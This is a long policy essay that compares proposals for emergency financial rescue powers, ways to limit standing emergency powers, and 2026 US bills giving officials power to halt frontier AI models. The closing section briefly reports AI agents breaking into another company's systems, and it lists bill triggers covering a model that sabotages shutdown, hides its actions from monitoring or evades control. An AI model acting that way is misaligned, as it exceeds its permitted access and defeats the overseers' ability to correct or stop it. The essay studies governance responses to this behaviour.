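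Ricks objects that requiring a finding of danger to the whole system excludes very little, because the failure of any large, well-connected firm might endanger it and nobody can reliably tell in advance whether it will. Before Lehman failed, Paulson and Bernanke assured colleagues that its trading partners had had time to protect themselves. The day after, the economist Kenneth Rogoff, an authority on financial crises, praised regulators for letting it fail, while acknowledging that the risks were real. Officials who remember this will tend to rescue the next large firm to be safe, and firms that expect such rescues have a reason to grow larger and more complicated.

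Cecchetti and Schoenholtz (2019), in *FEMA for Finance*, propose solving this problem with a trigger based on the source of the shock. They would at first allow Judge's guarantees only for disasters that start outside finance, such as a war or a large cyberattack, because banks do not cause these by taking too much risk. The power would also cover a clearinghouse, a firm that stands between the two sides of many trades, if hackers shut it down and nobody could replace it in time.

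The 2020 pandemic would presumably have met this test, but the 2008 crisis and the run on Silicon Valley Bank would not. The test therefore protects market discipline by leaving officials without the power in the kind of crisis that has most often required it. It would also be hard to apply when an outside shock brought down firms that were already weak. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz present it as a starting point, to be kept at least until officials have tested a procedure for closing large firms and shown more willingness to keep them safe.

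### One signature or three

On the weekend of March 11 and 12, 2023, three agencies agreed on the systemic risk exception by Sunday evening. This weakens the usual argument for giving the decision to one official, which is speed.

Judge's better argument is about accountability. After Lehman's bankruptcy, the Fed and the Treasury both said they had lacked the legal authority to save it. If one named official clearly had the power, that person would have to answer for refusing to use it as well as for using it, and officials elsewhere in government would have less excuse for stretching their own statutes. Judge would also let a majority of the leaders of any of five regulators, including the Fed and the FDIC, force the secretary to decide, though not to say yes.

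Cecchetti and Schoenholtz agree that the Treasury should choose which creditors to protect and which to leave with losses, because they think central bankers lack the democratic standing to do so. The secretary is not elected either, but serves a president who is. A politician could still use the power to help well-connected firms or time a rescue for an election. Judge concedes this risk and relies on the same political accountability to limit it.

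Requiring several signatures reduces that danger but introduces another. Suppose each of three agencies would approve a necessary rescue nine times in ten, and an unnecessary one two times in ten. If they decided independently, the chances that all three would approve are:

- for a necessary rescue, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73
- for an unnecessary one, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

Requiring three agencies to approve a rescue would, if they judged independently, stop nearly every needless rescue and more than a quarter of the necessary ones. In practice, agencies share information and join the same weekend calls, so they tend to vote the same way and both effects are smaller. That is roughly what happened with the bank debt guarantee of October 2008.

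### What the Treasury's signature does to the Fed

Since 2010, the law has required the Treasury's approval for emergency Fed lending. The argument for this requirement is that risky lending is a form of public spending. When the Fed loses money, it pays less of its profit to the Treasury, so taxpayers bear the loss. Judge adds that the change was smaller than it looks because, according to inside accounts, the Fed would not have supported Bear Stearns or AIG in 2008 without the secretary's agreement.

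The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation accepts that elected governments should control such spending, but argues that a joint signature hides who made the decision. Its example is the little-used Main Street programme of 2020. Press reports suggested that the Fed wanted easier terms and the Treasury resisted, but Randal Quarles, a Fed vice chair, told senators that the terms reflected the law's requirement that the Fed expect repayment. Congress had provided $454 billion, and the Treasury had not put $351.5 billion of it at risk by the time the programmes closed. Voters could not tell whom to blame, and the Committee fears that the Fed could lose its independence over interest rates as punishment for the Treasury's choices.

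Splitting the work by risk would make responsibility clearer. The Fed could make safe loans without risking a Treasury veto, but it could no longer veto risky ones itself. It could object to a Treasury programme only for lack of the staff or systems to run it.

The weak point is the line between safe and risky, which the Committee admits is hard to draw. Because the Treasury would draw it, a secretary who disliked the Fed's terms could call the programme risky and take it over. In Britain, the Bank of England judges a firm's condition. It lends to healthy firms as it sees fit but needs the Treasury's approval to lend to firms at risk. In exceptional cases, the British Treasury can order the Bank to make a risky loan through a separate company, with a promise to cover the losses. The Treasury used this power in 2020 to have the Bank buy companies' short-term debt. It is still unclear who would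 prevail if the Bank and the Treasury disagreed about whether a firm was at risk.

### Which tools, and for whom

A narrow list of tools lets officials and investors know what to expect, but it may omit the one a crisis requires, as the Treasury's first draft of TARP did. Gordon and Muller call it a fortunate accident that Congress widened that draft. Their own plan also lists its permitted uses, including capital injections, and they would restore the FDIC's power to guarantee bank debt.

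Judge takes the opposite approach and proposes a single tool, a guarantee, that can cover almost any firm. A guarantee can stop a run whatever its cause, but it cannot make an insolvent firm solvent. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz object that guaranteeing an insolvent firm only delays its closure. Meanwhile, short-term creditors get their money out, and the government can be repaid ahead of the remaining creditors, leaving less for them. Judge replies that the delay is intentional, because officials in the first week of a panic rarely know enough to allocate the losses well.

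Judge applies the plan to Bear Stearns in March 2008. A secretary who could guarantee debts across the market might have been willing to let Bear fail, because guarantees could have protected other firms the next day. Financial firms were stronger then than in September, so the crisis might have been smaller. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz reply that no procedure existed for closing an investment bank in an orderly way, so letting Bear fail might only have brought the crisis forward by six months. A guarantee power therefore depends heavily on the other tools available. Orderly liquidation authority now provides the missing procedure, but it has not yet been used.

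Ricks rejects broad coverage and would limit emergency support, wherever possible, to firms that accept bank-style regulation. Other firms could no longer borrow large amounts that creditors can withdraw at short notice. As evidence, Ricks cites Congress's decision in 1991 to make it easier for the Fed to lend to securities firms, a change the industry had lobbied for. In 1990 the chairman of the industry's trade association, a Goldman Sachs partner, told senators that he did not expect the Fed ever to use the power, because banks would lend once they knew that the Fed could.

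In the years that followed, short-term debt outside banks grew very rapidly. In 1990 finance workers earned about the same as others with similar education, but by 2006 they earned 50 per cent more. Ricks thinks the new backstop may have played a large part. The timing fits, but much else changed in finance during those years. Gordon and Muller draw the opposite lesson from the same clause, finding it hard to believe that firms took more risks because of a power that had not been used for some seventy years. Bear Stearns's lenders, at least, did not trust the power enough to keep lending to the firm.

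Judge considers Ricks's alternative unworkable, because financial firms keep inventing new forms of short-term debt outside whatever boundary regulators draw. Judge also thinks critics exaggerate the extra moral hazard, since investors already expect a rescue in a severe crisis, regardless of the law. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Emergency Guarantee Authority* (2019), another response to the proposal, likewise asks whether the 2010 limits would last through a full crisis. Ricks grants that this is the right comparison but still expects a new guarantee to add some risk-taking. For example, a hedge fund with large debts could borrow more cheaply if its lenders thought the secretary might protect them.

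The Committee's main addition would let the Fed buy assets as well as lend against them, so that what the law allows would depend on the substance of the help rather than its form. The Fed would then not need to set up a company and lend to it, as it did for Bear Stearns's mortgage assets.

### Money in the bank, a cap, or a blank cheque

Having the industry pay into a fund in advance addresses the complaint that taxpayers rescue bankers. It also gives cautious firms a reason to report reckless ones, whose losses they would share. Congress came close to creating such a fund in 2010. The House passed a bill with a $150 billion fund for closing failed firms, and an early Senate draft had one of $50 billion. Opponents called the money a bailout fund, and under the final law firms pay only after a failure. Gordon and Muller think this makes officials hesitate, because the public sees the Treasury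 spend money long before the industry repays it.

The sums are manageable. Collecting $250 billion over 20 years requires $12.5 billion a year. In October 2010 the Treasury expected to lose about $50 billion of the roughly $475 billion it would pay out under TARP, or 10.5 per cent. At that rate, losses on the full $1 trillion would be about $105 billion, or a little over eight years of payments. A worse crisis could cost far more.

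The time needed to build up the fund is a bigger problem than its size. Five years after its creation, the fund would hold $62.5 billion, so an early crisis would still begin with government borrowing. Regulators would also have to base each firm's payment on the danger it posed, which Gordon and Muller admit is especially difficult. A firm that had paid into the fund for years might feel entitled to a rescue.

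The Committee prefers a guarantee with a ceiling, because Congress is unlikely to set aside cash that officials may never need. A ceiling limits what officials can promise without another vote, but the Committee expects Congress would cover any excess, as investors already assume it would for deposit insurance. If investors believe that, the ceiling does more to limit officials than to reduce the final cost.

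Judge leaves the source of money largely open. Fees would pay for some losses and the Treasury for the rest, and Judge acknowledges that the legal limit on federal borrowing could get in the way. The guarantee of money market funds in 2008 worked with little money behind it, but investors may not always trust such a guarantee. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz say the secretary must always have large sums immediately available. Congress could let the Treasury borrow in advance and keep the proceeds at the Fed, though in a very large crisis the promise would still depend on Congress voting for more. They consider this dependence a strength because it keeps elected legislators involved.

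### A run on a Friday

A large hypothetical securities firm, which is not a bank, has run out of cash by Friday evening. Its accounts show $380 billion of assets and $350 billion of debts, of which $220 billion is long-term bonds and $130 billion is short-term loans. Lenders want $60 billion of those loans back on Monday, but the Fed would lend at most $40 billion against the firm's good collateral. Officials suspect the assets are really worth $340 billion, which would make the firm insolvent, and fear they could be worth only $280 billion.

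Under current law, the Fed cannot lend to just this one firm. The FDIC could take the firm over through orderly liquidation and borrow up to $38 billion, a tenth of the firm's assets, in the first month.

The table shows what each proposal would add. Posner's proposal is mainly about tools, so the example assumes that Congress adds them to section 13(3), keeps the signatures and finding that section requires, and removes its collateral rule and its ban on helping a single company. The last column assumes that the firm fails anyway, that its assets fetch $280 billion and that all lenders rank equally.

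| Proposal | Who must sign | What they must find | Possible offer by Monday | Loss if the firm fails, and who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Muller | Treasury, Fed and FDIC | Distress across the system that ordinary powers, including a takeover, cannot handle, and a threat of severe economic harm | $60 billion of new shares | $60 billion; large financial firms, after the Treasury advances what the fund lacks |
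| Judge | Treasury secretary, after consulting the president | A threat to financial stability, benefits from acting and no private alternative | A guarantee of the $130 billion of short-term loans | $26 billion, less fees; taxpayers |
| Posner | Normally five Fed governors and the Treasury secretary | "Unusual and exigent" circumstances | A $60 billion unsecured loan | $12 billion; taxpayers, through lower Fed profits |
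| Committee | Treasury secretary, with the Fed as agent | Significant credit risk, and severely impaired credit in general or across a broad sector | A $60 billion unsecured loan, from a programme open to similar firms | $12 billion; taxpayers, through the Treasury's guarantee |

Assets of $280 billion against debts of $350 billion leave lenders with 80 cents on the dollar, so the government loses a fifth of a $60 billion loan, or a fifth of the $130 billion it has guaranteed. Shareholders are repaid only after lenders, so the new shares are worth nothing.

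The option that costs the least if it fails is not the best rescue, though. If the assets are worth $340 billion, the loan replaces one debt with another and leaves the firm $10 billion short. The lenders of the other $70 billion in short-term debt can still run. The guarantee keeps them in place but leaves officials to deal with the $10 billion shortfall later. The new shares pay off Monday's lenders without adding new debt, so the firm owes $290 billion against assets of $340 billion and is solvent.

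The guarantee would be the easiest to arrange over a weekend, because the secretary could announce it to lenders without negotiating with the firm. Judge warns that it must also pay quickly. A lender who expects to wait months may run even if certain of getting all the money back. Buying shares would take longer, and the Treasury could do it by Monday only if the contracts had been drafted in advance.

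On Friday evening, the required finding may be a bigger obstacle than the signatures. Gordon and Muller's three agencies would have to conclude that an FDIC takeover was inadequate, and for a single firm they probably could not. They would let it fail and keep the fund for firms that its failure endangered. Under the Committee's plan, the Treasury could not act until credit had dried up across the firm's part of the market, which might not happen until after the firm had collapsed. Judge's secretary could act at once but might have announced in advance that the first firm to fail would get no help. With the stricter trigger that Cecchetti and Schoenholtz propose, the secretary could guarantee the firm's debts if lenders had left because hackers had disabled its payment systems as part of a wider attack, but not if they had left because they no longer believed its accounts.

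## Limiting a standing power: expiry, disclosure and review

A trigger, a list of signatories and a spending cap restrain officials when they use an emergency power. These limits do less to stop officials from continuing to use the power after the danger has passed, or from declaring an emergency where none exists. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, warns that leaders who want to govern by decree are strongly tempted to exploit crises or make them up. A power can also expire too soon, perhaps a few months before the next panic.

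### A majority that has to grow

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to make emergency powers expire. Ackerman (2004) focused on terrorist attacks, after which governments may detain people without the usual evidence. He thought such attacks seldom threaten a democracy's survival, and that the greater danger is that temporary measures become permanent. Under his plan, the government needs more votes each time it asks to extend its emergency powers.

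| Period | Approval needed | Votes in the House (435 seats) | Votes in the Senate (100 seats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is away | None | – | – |
| Next two or three months | Majority | 218 | 51 |
| Next two months | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| Next two months | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 348 | 80 |

A president who expects to need opposition votes soon has a reason to use the power mildly. The plan also helps cautious legislators, who can support the emergency while the public is frightened and vote against it later without looking weak. A president cannot avoid the rising threshold by letting an emergency lapse and declaring another, because a new declaration would need as large a majority as the last renewal. That requirement would fall by one step every two months.

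Legislators need information before they vote, so Ackerman would give the opposition most of the seats on the oversight committees, which would have immediate access to all government documents. When the emergency ended, an opposition-led inquiry would have a year to publish a report.

The plan works only if enough legislators are willing to vote no. At the 80 per cent stage, 88 House members could end an emergency. Ackerman cites an American Civil Liberties Union scorecard showing that, in the Congress that sat during the September 11 attacks, 115 House members had sided with the group on at least 80 per cent of the issues it tracked.

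Ackerman did not design the plan for banking crises, and TARP shows why it would suit them badly. The rescue law won 263 votes in the House in October 2008. With the same support at each renewal, it would have passed the 60 per cent vote by two votes and failed the 70 per cent vote by 42. It would have failed in February or March 2009, as American share prices approached their lowest point of the crisis. Creditors would have foreseen this, and lenders who think a guarantee may not be renewed have a reason to withdraw their money before the vote.

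Unlike detention, a guarantee depends on people's confidence that it will continue. A drafter who wants a financial law to require growing majorities to renew powers should therefore apply that requirement only to new commitments and let existing guarantees run until the debts fall due.

### Whether Congress would say no

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), Posner and Vermeule doubt that legislatures can control a government during an emergency. They borrow the German jurist Carl Schmitt's idea that legislatures and courts "come too late". Before a crisis, legislators have little reason to spend time on a danger that may never arrive. Once it arrives, they are too slow and know too little to manage it, so they hand power to the executive. By their account, Congress pushes back a little but grants most of what the president asks for.

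They find this pattern in both 2001 and 2008, when officials began by using old laws and then asked for more power. The Bush administration went after al-Qaeda's money partly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Congress had passed in 1977 to restrain presidents. In September 2001 the administration asked for open-ended authority to prevent terrorism, but Congress authorized only force against those connected with the attacks. Congress also put an expiry date on some of the surveillance powers it granted that October. In 2008 it made the Treasury's $700 billion available in instalments and subject to oversight, but it also granted powers the administration had not requested, such as buying shares in troubled firms. Each time the executive had to accept new conditions but ended up with far more power than before.

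The courts acted even later, and the Supreme Court did not rule on the merits of a counterterrorism case until 2004. It ruled against the administration in 2006 and 2008 but did not order anyone's release in either case. Ackerman is similarly pessimistic about judges, citing the Supreme Court's approval of the wartime detention of Japanese Americans, for which Congress paid compensation only in 1988.

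Both episodes support the claim that Congress grants large powers in a crisis. They are weaker evidence that limits are useless, because some of the terms Congress added in 2008 had real effects. Posner and Vermeule also take existing institutions as given and set aside proposals for constitutional reform. Ackerman's plan would change those institutions so that an emergency ends if Congress does nothing.

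Wallach, the historian of the 2008 rescues, has another answer to the Schmittian view. He accepts that officials pieced together whatever authority they could find, but points out that no charismatic leader claiming to speak for the whole people emerged as a result. The New Rambler's *Crisis Lawyering* quotes the passage.

### Renewal without a vote

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 is a long-running test of both arguments. A president who declares a national emergency can use special powers that Congress has written into many other laws. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice and sends it to Congress in the 90 days before the anniversary. Renewal does not require a vote in Congress, and the president can renew any number of times.

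Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency by a resolution that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled such resolutions unconstitutional in 1983. Ben Diamond explains in *One Emergency After Another* (2026) that Congress now in effect needs two-thirds of each chamber to end an emergency against the president's wishes.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) shows at least 45 emergencies still in force in June 2026, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a slightly higher figure in its title. The oldest dates from November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. According to The Spokesman-Review (2025), presidents from Ronald Reagan to Joe Biden declared about seven emergencies per four-year term,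 and Donald Trump declared as many in the first month of his second term.

A long-running emergency is not necessarily an abuse. Most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals, which many members of Congress would probably vote to keep. The energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025, which Diamond criticises, is easier to call a pretext. Trump justified it by saying that the country produced too little energy, while his administration was trying to block new wind farms.

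The act's expiry rule ends an emergency that nobody renews, which seems to be how the 2009 swine flu emergency lapsed, but it doesn't stop a president who wants to continue one. Congress can also end an emergency if the president agrees, as it did in April 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid emergency.

In February 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall. The House voted to end it by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, the House failed to override him, and the emergency lasted until Biden ended it in January 2021. Under Ackerman's rules, the same votes would have ended it within weeks, because Trump would have needed a majority to continue it. Congress did object, contrary to what Posner and Vermeule would lead one to expect, but the law no longer let a simple majority end an emergency without the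 president's agreement.

### What the tariff ruling limited

Under IEEPA, a president who declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat may "regulate" imports, among other things. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and became the first president to use the act to impose tariffs, which he applied to almost every country. He raised one of the rates on Chinese goods from 34 to 125 per cent in about a week.

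On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that Congress does not hand over its taxing power by letting a president "regulate" something. Three of the six, including Chief Justice John Roberts, also relied on the principle that Congress must speak clearly when it delegates a power this large, and they refused to make an exception for emergency laws. The other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

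The Court did not decide whether drug trafficking or trade deficits were genuine emergencies, and Trump renewed the trade deficit emergency a month later. The government had collected more than $130 billion in tariffs before the ruling, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Within hours of the ruling, it imposed replacement tariffs under another trade law, which limits them to 15 per cent and 150 days.

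Courts were slow here too, since the first of these tariffs dated from February 2025. But they did enforce a limit on what the president could do with an emergency, though they have seldom enforced limits on the decision to declare one. A drafter who wants judges to police a power should therefore place the important limits on its scope, amount and duration. Judges can easily check whether a 150-day limit has passed, but few will contradict a president about what counts as unusual.

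The ruling might also make it riskier to stretch an old financial statute. In 2008 the Treasury relied on a vague phrase in the Gold Reserve Act to guarantee money market funds. Judges who demand clear language for large powers might reject that today, but only if somebody harmed by the guarantee sued, and it is hard to think who that would be.

### Expiry dates: TARP and a Japanese law

TARP's fixed expiry date ended the Treasury's authority to make new commitments in October 2010. Opponents did not need to win a vote or override a veto, and the Treasury secretary had no further extension to use. The Treasury could still manage and sell the investments it had already made, so the deadline did not force a fire sale. The drawback is that American officials now have no general power to inject capital.

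An emergency power can expire shortly before it is needed, as happened in Japan. A 2004 law let the government put capital into banks, mainly regional ones, that applied by the end of March 2008. Only two banks had used it by then, and the law lapsed less than six months before Lehman Brothers failed. Parliament revived the law in December 2008 and raised the money available from 2 trillion to 12 trillion yen.

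After the lapse, Japan still had a separate, permanent law that allows capital injections when the prime minister finds a threat to the financial system. But for most of 2008, a regional bank that merely needed strengthening had no programme to apply to. Low demand before 2008 had been a poor predictor of whether the country would need the lapsed law.

Suppose a power runs for five years and the legislature then takes nine months to renew it. The country lacks the power for 9 months in every 69, so a crisis that begins at a random date has a 13 per cent chance of starting while the power is lapsed.

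A drafter can avoid the gap by keeping a power in force but setting an expiry date for each use of it. Section 13(3), which is permanent, already works this way because the Fed limits each lending programme to one year. But the officials who run a programme can extend it repeatedly if the Treasury secretary agrees. Congress could let them approve the first year and require a congressional vote for any extension.

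An expiry date forces a legislature to decide whether to keep a power, but it cannot stop a later legislature from keeping it. According to *Permanent Emergency*, the French parliament let a state of emergency end in 2017 but first wrote several of its measures into permanent law, including warrantless restrictions on people's movements.

### When to name the borrowers

Publishing the names of firms that receive emergency loans helps the public detect favouritism, but it may frighten away firms that need the money. In 2008 the Fed kept most names secret. The Week's *The quiet authoritarianism of the bank bailout* (2018) reports that full details of the Fed's dollar lending to foreign central banks emerged only after a lawsuit, which the Fed fought as far as the Supreme Court. Fourteen central banks received dollars. Two other countries asked and were refused, and in 2018 the public still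 did not know which ones.

Dodd-Frank replaced secrecy with delay. The Fed must publish each borrower's name, the amount, the interest rate and the collateral:

- one year after it closes an emergency programme
- about two years after an ordinary discount window loan

Congressional committees learn the names of emergency borrowers within days, but the Fed's chairman can ask that only the committees' leaders see them.

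A two-year delay in naming borrowers protects a bank that fears a run this week, provided its name does not become known sooner. It may, because the Fed publishes each regional Reserve Bank's total lending every week. If lending jumps in a region where only one large bank is in trouble, traders can guess who borrowed.

Banks were reluctant to borrow from the Fed before Dodd-Frank required delayed publication of its loans, so that rule cannot be the main cause of their reluctance. Alvarez and colleagues recall that the Fed encouraged banks to use the discount window in August 2007, but many feared that borrowing would make them look desperate. In December 2007 the Fed's Board approved regular loan auctions to remove the stigma. A longer publication delay would therefore probably do little to increase borrowing, and it would make the loans harder to scrutinise.

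In 2020 the Fed published the names of borrowers every month for the programmes that used CARES Act money, which mostly helped companies, cities and states. It kept the usual delay in naming borrowers for programmes that supported securities dealers and money market funds. The distinction was useful because a manufacturer has no depositors who might run when they learn that it borrowed.

Auditors can examine information that has not yet been made public. The Congressional Research Service notes that Dodd-Frank required GAO to examine the Fed's emergency lending. In 2011 GAO reported that the Fed had awarded most of its largest crisis contracts without competition, and it recommended clearer rules on conflicts of interest. Such findings can improve the next programme but come too late to change the one being audited.

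### The AIG shareholders' suit

The biggest court test of the Fed's 2008 lending concerned the nearly 80 per cent stake in AIG that the government took as part of the price of its loan. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the insurer's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued the United States for about $40 billion.

In June 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Fed had broken the law. He held that section 13(3) let it charge interest on a loan but not take ownership of the borrower. But he awarded Starr nothing, because damages depend on what the shareholders would have had if the government had not acted unlawfully. Wheeler concluded that without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worthless. The shareholders were better off keeping about a fifth of a company that survived.

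The result depends on what one compares the rescue with. Compared with a loan on the same terms but without the shares, the rescue left the shareholders much worse off. Wheeler compared it with no loan at all, because the Fed had no duty to lend. He acknowledged the troubling consequence that a government rescuing a firm from bankruptcy could ignore the limits in section 13(3), knowing it would never have to pay.

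Both sides appealed. In May 2017 a federal appeals court held that the claim over the stake belonged to AIG, not its shareholders, and AIG's board had decided in 2013 not to sue. The court therefore set aside Wheeler's finding that the Fed had acted illegally, without deciding whether he was right. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

Almost a decade of crisis and litigation produced no binding decision on whether the Fed may take shares in return for a loan. A rescued firm seldom wants to sue, its shareholders may not be allowed to, and taxpayers usually have no standing. The holders of Credit Suisse's cancelled bonds were in a stronger position to sue because the state had taken something from them directly. A legislature that cares about this question should settle it in the statute, since lawsuits may never do so.

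### Twenty billion dollars for Argentina

In October 2025 the US Treasury tested the few legal limits on its use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund. On October 9 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the Treasury had bought Argentine pesos and agreed to a $20 billion currency swap with Argentina's central bank. In a swap, each side hands over its own currency and they later reverse the exchange. The peso had been under pressure before Argentina's congressional elections on October 26. On October 14 President Trump, an ally of Argentina's president, Javier Milei, said that the United States would not be generous with Argentina if Milei lost.

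Bessent denied that this was a bailout. He argued that Argentina was an important ally whose stability mattered to the region, that the peso was undervalued, and that the fund had never lost money. Milei's party won the election. Argentina drew about $2.5 billion and had repaid it by January 2026. Bessent said American taxpayers had made a profit.

The law gave critics few grounds for a challenge. The secretary needs the president's approval and must act consistently with American commitments to the International Monetary Fund on stable exchange rates. If a loan to a foreign government lasts more than six months in any year, the president must tell Congress that unique or emergency circumstances require it. The secretary doesn't have to find that the American financial system is in danger, and no other official may review the decision.

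Buying pesos fits a currency fund better than guaranteeing money market funds did in 2008. But the United States was plainly in an emergency of its own in 2008, unlike in October 2025. The repayment supports Bessent's view of the financial risk but does not address the complaint that the Treasury was helping a friendly government before an election. Success is a poor test of misuse because people are likely to accept improvisations that work, as Wallach writes in Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*.

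The Treasury must send two congressional committees a statement of the fund's transactions within 30 days of the end of each month, so disclosure for October would have come at the end of November, too late to matter. A lawsuit was unlikely because nobody could easily show a loss. A rule like Ackerman's would have required a vote of Congress by October 23 at the latest, three days before Argentines voted. A trigger would also have helped by requiring Bessent to state in writing what threat to the United States justified the purchase.

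The operation could also have made it harder for the Treasury to respond to a financial panic at home. In March 2023 the Treasury pledged $25 billion from the same fund to back the Fed's lending to banks. If Argentina had drawn the full $20 billion, the Treasury would have had much less to pledge in another bank run.

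## Emergency powers over frontier AI: existing law, the bills of 2026 and the limits of the financial model

In a financial panic, officials offer money or guarantees to firms that usually want them. The emergency powers that legislators proposed for artificial intelligence in 2026 would instead let officials order a company to stop or restrict a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, because it might kill people or cause enormous damage. By early December 2026, Congress had several such proposals before it and had enacted none.

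### What officials can order now

No American statute expressly lets an official halt a frontier model because it is dangerous. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up federal reviews of new frontier models. Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ-Roll Call, described the reviews as voluntary. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework the day after the signing.

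The reviews no longer look entirely voluntary. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a Senate bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on superintelligence, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

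The administration is reportedly holding back releases without stating its criteria. Developers cannot know what would satisfy officials, and the public cannot tell whether a delay is due to a danger in the model or a dispute with the company. A developer could presumably refuse to wait, but it might lose government contracts and goodwill. Wallach used the term "soft power" for this kind of pressure, which the Treasury put on JPMorgan in 2008.

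If a developer refused in a real emergency, government lawyers would have to search older statutes, as they did in 2008. None of the likeliest candidates fits well:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a foreign threat, and a model that an American company built and runs at home is hard to describe as one.
- The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication, but only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one.
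- The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and demand information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on large training runs. Telling a firm what to supply is different from telling it to stop.

The Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026 suggests that judges would want clearer wording than this. A developer would also have the money and the motive to sue, unlike the savers the Treasury protected in 2008 by stretching a statute.

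Europe has more explicit powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but this power is part of ordinary enforcement and was not designed for emergencies. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, and the regulations may prohibit activities or requisition property. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does, though ministers can make new ones. The government did not use the act during the Covid pandemic, and its reach over an AI company is untested.

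### The bills before Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked the bill to an incident that became public that week, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. But Lieu's draft is dated July 13, so at least some of the work on the bill was done before the incident became public.

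Another group introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) at the same time. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill pending in committee. Targeted News Service reports that one of the sponsors, Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version on November 19 and promised the full text later. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the July bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the new one. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as safety disclosure and auditing. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

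The table compares Lieu's draft with section 8 of the July FRONTIER text. The revision may change some of the FRONTIER terms.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed incident "has occurred" outside structured testing | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | The homeland security secretary, through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | The commerce secretary, after consulting an under secretary for AI security |
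| Who can receive an order | Companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from models whose computing cost more than $100 million | Any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| What officials can order | Stop the model running, cut off users or shut the model down | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
| How long an order lasts | No limit | Up to 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
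| Review | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours; a federal appeals court within 60 days | A hearing before the secretary; a federal district court once the order is final |
| Highest civil fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has the lower threshold for harm. It would let officials act after ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from conduct that nobody intended. They could also act when no harm had occurred if a model had sabotaged a shutdown, hidden its actions from a monitoring system, or pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

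The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given help with a weapon that is not publicly available, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

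The two bills would also exclude different companies. The Kill Switch Act's revenue test would exclude a start-up with a very capable model and few customers. A FRONTIER order could still cover that start-up, because FRONTIER uses a computing-power threshold instead. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, FRONTIER would not cover those models until Congress amended it. The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would let the homeland security secretary revise its definitions every year.

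Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials would not have to detect an emergency in time, because the model would stay off the market until they approved it. But the July incident began while a model was still in testing, and requiring approval before release would not by itself address that stage.

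The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its House sponsors released an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues call it stronger than MONITOR or FRONTIER. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would test them before any use, including internal use. The commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

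The secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the Act's other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. If the provisions for evaluators are among those delayed, then for over a year officials would have the power to stop a model but little independent evidence about when to use it. Bank regulators, by contrast, already had examiners' reports on Silicon Valley Bank when it failed.

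A proposed British amendment would create an emergency power over the data centres where AI models run. This could help where an order to a developer would not, for example if thieves had copied a model and were running it on rented machines. But the same data centre may also serve hospitals and banks, and the thieves could move to another country.

### The FRONTIER Act as a calendar

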